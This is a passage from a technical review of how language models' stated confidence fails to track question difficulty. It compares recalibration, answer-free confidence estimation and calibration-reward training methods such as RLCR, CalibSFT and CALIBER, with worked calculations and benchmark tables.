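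ECE can fall without confidence responding better to difficulty. At the setting where Llama's ECE was 0.02, its Brier score was 0.161. A model that stated 20% confidence in every answer and was right 20% of the time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The intervention may therefore have mostly moved the model's usual level of confidence closer to its average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate hard questions from easy ones, so their results can't show whether this happened.

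The components can't fully explain the hard-easy effect either. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model had 20 points added to its confidence, up to the limit of 100%. It would state 70% when the true chance is 50%, and 100% when the true chance is 90%. Its overconfidence would fall from 20 points on the hard question to 10 on the easy one, because confidence can't exceed 100%. But the model would still be overconfident on both, so adding a fixed amount to confidence doesn't explain underconfidence on easy tests.

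### The effect of post-training

Post-training may be one of the things that push confidence upward. If the people who rate a model's replies prefer confident ones, reinforcement learning from human feedback will reward the model for sounding confident. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues in support. However, Zhao and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of stated confidence that can be reasonably well calibrated. They cite a paper by Leng and colleagues, first released in 2024, for the claim that this training can raise stated confidence further above accuracy.

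Newer evidence, such as the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, comes mostly from token probabilities. Stated confidence is harder to compare before and after tuning because base models often don't follow instructions to rate their own answers. Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and suggest comparing the same model before and after each stage of post-training.

None of these results includes the hard-easy slope of stated confidence both before and after post-training, and the slope can't be inferred from a rise in average confidence. If post-training added the same amount to every stated confidence, the slope would change only where confidence reached 100%. If the model instead learned to write 90% for every question, the slope would rise to 1.

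The closest available evidence comes from LifeEval, which compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models with the same base model but different post-training. V3 wrote a multiple of 5% in every answer, while R1 did so much less often and had a far smaller slope. Some forms of post-training may therefore make confidence respond more to difficulty, unless R1's advantage came from knowing the life tables.

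### What each explanation predicts when difficulty is visible

LifeEval can help separate these explanations because the question gives the radius. The true chance of being right averaged about 10% at a radius of 1 year and 92% at 20 years. The table shows roughly the confidence a model would state under each explanation if nothing else were wrong with its confidence.

| Explanation | Confidence at 1 year | Confidence at 20 years | Slope |
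|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible caution, with difficulty fully visible | 10% | 92% | 0 |
| Random error of 14 points | 12% | 89% | 0.06 |
| Constant upward push of 20 points | 30% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Habitual level of 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Observed average of eleven models | 34% | 81% | 0.44 |

If the cutoffs didn't depend on the radius, the slope would also be 1, because a model would give its guess the same confidence whether the guess had to be within 1 year of the correct answer or within 20.

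The observed average combines models that behaved very differently. The reasoning models' mean slope of 0.168 is fairly close to what sensible caution or moderate random error would produce, but the chat models' mean slope of 0.732 is not. Random error alone could raise the average confidence at 1 year from 9.6% to 34.2% only if it were about 59 points in each direction, so that a model stated 68% half the time and 0% the other half.

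Claude Haiku 3 has a slope of almost 1 and a mean confidence of about 80%, which is almost exactly what a habitual confidence level would produce. Sensible caution would produce this result only if the model had no indication of how hard each question was, but the radius clearly indicates difficulty.

GPT-4o is a less extreme case. Its mean confidence of 59.8% was close to its average accuracy of 54.5%, so neither a strong upward bias nor a fixed confidence level of 80% describes it well. With a slope of 0.604, it lowered its confidence by about 4 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty. A cautious judge with poor information about difficulty would respond similarly, but in this case the question contained that information.

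Caution is a more plausible explanation on ordinary test questions, which don't include a number that determines their difficulty. Even there, Bao and colleagues found signs of difficulty in models' behavior, which suggests that models have information they don't use. Habitual confidence levels aren't completely fixed either, since the strongest models in *ConfidenceBench* lowered their confidence on the unknowable questions.

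The spread of a model's stated confidence at a single radius would help distinguish random error from habit. Random error large enough to explain the chat models' results would make their stated confidence vary widely among equally hard questions, while a habitual level of confidence would keep it within a narrow range. Michael and colleagues report averages and correlations for LifeEval but not this spread.

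## What reduces the effect?

Training a model with rewards for well-calibrated confidence can lower the hard-easy slope, and so can asking for its confidence separately from its answers. Recalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores after the model has produced them, mostly changes their average.

A method can lower calibration error without reducing the effect. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question and gets 90% right on an easy test and 30% right on a hard one. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence lowers the average error over the two tests from 35 points to 30. But overconfidence still rises one point for every point that accuracy falls (a slope of 1), and the model is now 15 points underconfident on the easy test. A method reduces the effect only if it lowers confidence more on hard questions than on easy ones.

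### The limit of a single recalibration map

To recalibrate a model, researchers take questions with known answers and check how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If it is right 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence, they replace every later 80% with 60%, regardless of the question.

Suppose a model gives two questions 80% confidence, but its true chances of being right are 95% on the first and 65% on the second. Any single map from old to new confidence gives both questions the same number, so their errors still differ by 30 points. At 80%, the model is 15 points underconfident on the first question and 15 points overconfident on the second. Changing the number can reduce the error on one question only by increasing it on the other.

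Chat models often reuse a few confidence values, so different questions get the same one. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of its answers across 12 sets of questions. No map from stated confidence to adjusted confidence can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that half.

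Temperature scaling is a map of this kind for token probabilities. It divides the logit z of every option by a number T, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

new probability of option i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options and a temperature of 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Researchers choose the temperature that best fits a set of questions with known answers and apply it to every question. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models with a temperature adjustment.

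Temperature scaling can lower the slope somewhat if confidence already differs between easy and hard questions. With T = 2, 99% confidence on an easy question falls to 91% and 90% confidence on a hard one falls to 75%, so the difference grows from 9 points to 16. If confidence starts at 90% on both questions, it falls to 75% on both and there is still no difference.

A short calculation shows how much a map can achieve. Let c be the model's confidence on a question, p its true chance of being right, and r the correlation between them. The straight-line map that brings confidence closest to p multiplies differences in c by Cov(c, p) / Var(c). After this correction,

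hard-easy slope = 1 − Cov(c, p)² / [Var(c) × Var(p)] = 1 − r²

On LifeEval, where Michael and colleagues knew p, the correlation averaged 0.48 for chat models. After recalibration, a model with that correlation would have a slope of 0.77, about the same as the chat models' average slope of 0.732 without recalibration. Recalibration would therefore fix the model's average confidence but leave the hard-easy effect in place. A steeper map could bring the slope to 0, but it would also magnify the random variation in the model's confidence, so the corrected numbers would vary about twice as much as the true chances.

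A map that corrects a model's confidence also depends on the questions used to fit it. When Ma and colleagues fitted a map on hard arithmetic problems and applied it to easier ones, the corrected confidence was far too low.

### Adding signs of difficulty

A correction can separate two questions with the same confidence if it also uses some other sign of how hard they are. One simple form is

log-odds of new confidence = a + b × (log-odds of old confidence) + d × (sign of difficulty)

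Researchers fit a, b and d on questions with known answers. With two options, temperature scaling is the special case where a = d = 0 and b = 1/T. Answer instability and solution length could serve as the sign of difficulty. Bao and colleagues found that both track difficulty in mathematics.

An imperfect sign of difficulty removes only part of the effect. Suppose there are equal numbers of the two kinds of question above, all with 80% confidence, and the sign labels each question correctly 80% of the time. The model then answers correctly 89% of the questions labeled easy and 71% of those labeled hard, so the correction sets its confidence to those values. Mean confidence becomes 85.4% on the questions that are actually easy and 74.6% on those that are actually hard. The slope falls from 1 to 0.64.

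Comparisons between questions are another possible sign. Shrivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4o and four other models which of two questions they were more confident about, and turned the choices into scores, as the study of code models did. To grade the scores, they calculated how accurate a model would be if it could skip the questions it was least confident about, averaged over every possible share of skipped questions. Across 14 multiple-choice tests, this measure was 3.5% higher on average with these scores than with the confidence the models stated directly.

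Comparing questions can reveal differences in a model's confidence that are lost when it reports 0.9 for each one. But researchers would still have to convert the comparison scores into probabilities before computing a slope. If all the questions come from one test, the scores also can't show that the whole test is hard.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues developed answer-free confidence estimation, a method that needs no extra training or correction. In one prompt, they show the model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly. In a separate prompt, they ask it to answer them. The model's confidence on that group of questions is its estimate divided by ten.

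The table compares this method with the plain prompt. It gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the three expert subjects and over high school and college biology, the two easiest sets.

| Model | Expert, plain | Expert, answer-free | Biology, plain | Biology, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.1 | 16.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

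Calibration improved greatly for all three models on the expert questions, but it got much worse for two of them on the easy ones. On college biology, Llama 3 70B's ECE rose from 1.4 points to 17.1. It got 90% of those questions right, so overconfidence can explain at most 10 of the 17.1 points, and the rest must be underconfidence.

Xu and colleagues state that the method reduced GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4%, but their results for the nine sets of questions give a reduction of about 43%, from 23.2 points to 13.2. The 58.4% figure matches Claude 3 Sonnet's results, where the average fell from 33.2 to 13.8. The paper appears to have swapped the two models' averages.

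The losses on easy questions suggest that the answer-free method lowered confidence in general, but the slope also fell. The ECE values put an upper limit on the slope between any two question sets. Between high school biology and expert chemistry, the slope with the answer-free method was at most 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.58 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. If the error on expert chemistry was all overconfidence, the slopes with the plain prompt were between about 0.8 and 0.9 for all three models.

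GPT-4o's improvement was the most selective. Its confidence fell by about 30 points on expert chemistry, but by less than 10 in high school biology if its remaining error there was underconfidence. Llama 3 70B's confidence fell by about 25 points in chemistry and by 10 to 14 in biology, so a large part of its change was a general reduction in confidence.

The improvement seems to come more from separating the estimate from the answers than from estimating a score out of ten. In the quiz version of the prompt, the models also estimated a score for ten questions, but they answered the questions in the same reply. Their average ECE on expert questions was 28 points for GPT-4o, 39 for Llama 3 70B and 50 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so that it defaults to a typical confidence level, but they did not test this explanation.

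On open-ended factual questions, the method overcorrected. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 75% on NQ-open, where it got 74% right, and 25% on SimpleQA, where it got 36% right. It was 11 points underconfident on the harder set, and the slope was about −0.3, compared with 1.2 for the plain prompt. The paper lists an ECE of 6 points for SimpleQA, which can't be right if the average gap is 11. Each mean is also based on only about ten estimates, because each set had 100 questions and each prompt covered ten of them.

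A more basic limitation is that the method gives every question in a group of ten the same confidence. If a group mixes easy and hard questions, the slope within the group is exactly 1, and a user can't tell from the estimate which answers to check. The method works best for judging whether a batch of similar questions is too hard for a model.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward them only for being right. The confidence the model states then has no effect on its reward. A method called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, adds a penalty for poor confidence:

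reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The expected squared-error penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct. Stating 90% when the true chance is 30% adds 0.36 to the average penalty, so the reward favors confidence whose error does not change with difficulty, as long as the model can tell hard questions from easy ones.

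This kind of reward lowers the slope. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without it, using mathematics problems with numerical answers. The version rewarded only for right answers got 83% of similar problems and 5% of the SimpleQA questions right. Its mean confidence was about 99% on both sets, so its slope was 1.0. The version trained with RLCR had similar accuracy and a slope between 0.53 and 0.60, if its error on SimpleQA was all overconfidence. The two sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the slopes are useful mainly for comparing models tested on both.

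### Why a reward isn't enough

A model trained with RLCR can still be underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested this on Qwen3 8B. After training, the model's accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. It was about 6 points underconfident on MATH-500 and 23.0 points overconfident on MinervaMath, which gives a slope of 0.75.

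The study traces the problem to the confidence prior, meaning the confidence levels a model uses before reinforcement learning. Three models, including Qwen3 8B, stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that almost never writes 30% has almost no chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward on a hard question.

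The mathematics makes this precise. Suppose the model writes confidence level i with probability πᵢ, that level earns an average reward of uᵢ, and the average reward over all levels is J. Training then pushes the logit for that level at a rate of

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

If the model writes 30% once in 1,000 responses, the push toward 30% is only a thousandth of the difference in reward.

The researchers therefore added a fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning:

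1. The original model answers each training problem 50 times, which gives its success rate q on that problem.
2. Each response gets a new confidence of 0.5q + 0.5z. For a problem with a success rate of 30%, this is 65% for right answers and 15% for wrong ones, and the average is still 30%.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for every confidence level. Without this step, 61% of the new confidences would be exactly 0% or 100%.
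4. The model learns to write the new confidence for every response, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from correct responses.

The table gives ECE in percentage points for the original model, for each kind of training alone, and for both together. The accuracy column is for both together.

| Test | Accuracy | Original | CalibSFT only | RLCR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 3.4 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
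| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 13.3 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 55.3% | 36.9 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 10.7 |
| MinervaMath | 51.9% | 47.7 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 42.3% | 40.6 | 35.2 | 29.1 | 7.8 |

On its own, CalibSFT mostly lowered confidence. The original model was more than 90% confident on both GSM8K and MinervaMath. After CalibSFT, its mean confidence was about 64% on GSM8K, where it got 95% right, and 62% on MinervaMath, where it got 45% right. These means assume that its errors were all underconfidence on GSM8K and all overconfidence on MinervaMath. The slope between the two tests stayed close to 1, meaning that overconfidence still rose by about one point for each point that accuracy fell. The drop in confidence probably came from the balanced training data, whose average confidence was near 50%. However, the model did respond to some kinds of difficulty. Its mean confidence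 was at most 42% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems of which it solved 36%.

Besides lowering confidence, the combination reduced the slope between MATH-500 and MinervaMath from 0.75 with RLCR alone to at most 0.41. On LiveBench Reasoning, about half of the improvement came from accuracy rising from 32% to 42%.

The study also splits the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident bins, which helps distinguish a smaller slope from a general reduction in confidence. When the researchers added CalibSFT to RLCR, the average overconfident part on eight mathematics tests fell from 9.7 points to 7.3, and the underconfident part fell from 4.8 to 1.3. Lowering every confidence would have increased the underconfident part. On eight tests outside mathematics, the overconfident part fell from 31.0 points to 14.8, but the underconfident part rose from 0.2 to 3.4, so a general reduction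 probably explains some of the improvement on those tests.

Large calibration errors remained on the hardest factual questions. On NQ-Open, the combined training lowered ECE from 52.4 points to 30.9, with an accuracy of 24%. CalibSFT didn't always lower ECE. The researchers combined it with five reinforcement learning methods and tested each on 16 benchmarks, and ECE fell in 61 of the 80 comparisons. Adding it to DCPO, one of the five methods, raised ECE from 2.3 points to 13.6 on DROP, a reading test on which the model got more than 80% right.

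### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model attempts each training problem 32 times. The reward compares the first confidence with the share of attempts that succeed, because the model has seen only the question at that point. It compares the second confidence with whether the answer it follows is right.

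The paper doesn't report results by difficulty level, but its four tests differ greatly in accuracy. The table gives accuracy and mean confidence in percent, calculated from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B before | 7B after | 30B accuracy | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 78 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 93 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | 63 | 59 | 71 | 57 | 89 | 68 |
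| GPQA | 38 | 52 | 43 | 58 | 89 | 59 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 37 | 35 | 5 | 88 | 45 |

The larger model's first confidence, given before reasoning, barely responded to difficulty. The model's slope between the mathematics test BigMathDigits and SimpleQA was 0.93 before reasoning and 0.51 afterward. The smaller model's slope was 0.49 before reasoning and 0.42 afterward, so its first confidence reflected much of the difficulty from the questions alone. Training may explain this difference. Finlay and colleagues found that the first confidence tends to collapse to a few values, so they began by training it alone, for 400 steps in the smaller model but 100 in the larger one.

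CALIBER's advantage over RLCR, a simpler calibration reward, also depended on the model. In the smaller model, RLCR left a slope of at least 0.62, compared with 0.42 for CALIBER. In the larger model, CALIBER's slope of 0.51 was only slightly below RLCR's, and a simplified version of DCPO did about as well as CALIBER. Accuracy on the mathematics test was 1 to 2 points lower with CALIBER than with training that rewarded only correct answers.

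Another method in the comparison, CoCA-lite, shows why ECE on a single test can mislead. It trains the model to state one confidence before reasoning. In the larger model, its ECE on BigMathDigits was 2.3 points, almost as low as CALIBER's 2.2, but its confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and its ECE on SimpleQA was 75.6 points. Its slope between the two tests was at least 0.94, so the model had learned a confidence level that suited the mathematics problems and kept using it on SimpleQA questions, which it almost always got wrong.
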